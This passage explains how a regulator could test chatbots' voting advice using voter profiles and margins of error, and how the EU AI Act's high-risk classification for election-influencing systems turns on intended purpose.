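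A regulator that only wants to warn voters doesn't need to rank chatbots precisely. With 100 voter profiles per party, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the advice is poor. The regulator should still run each profile several times, because a voter may ask only once.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election or how people vote. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It depends on a system's intended purpose, not on a neutrality score, so even a perfectly balanced system could be high-risk. A general chatbot that gives voting advice only when asked doesn't clearly fit the description, even if it is strongly slanted.
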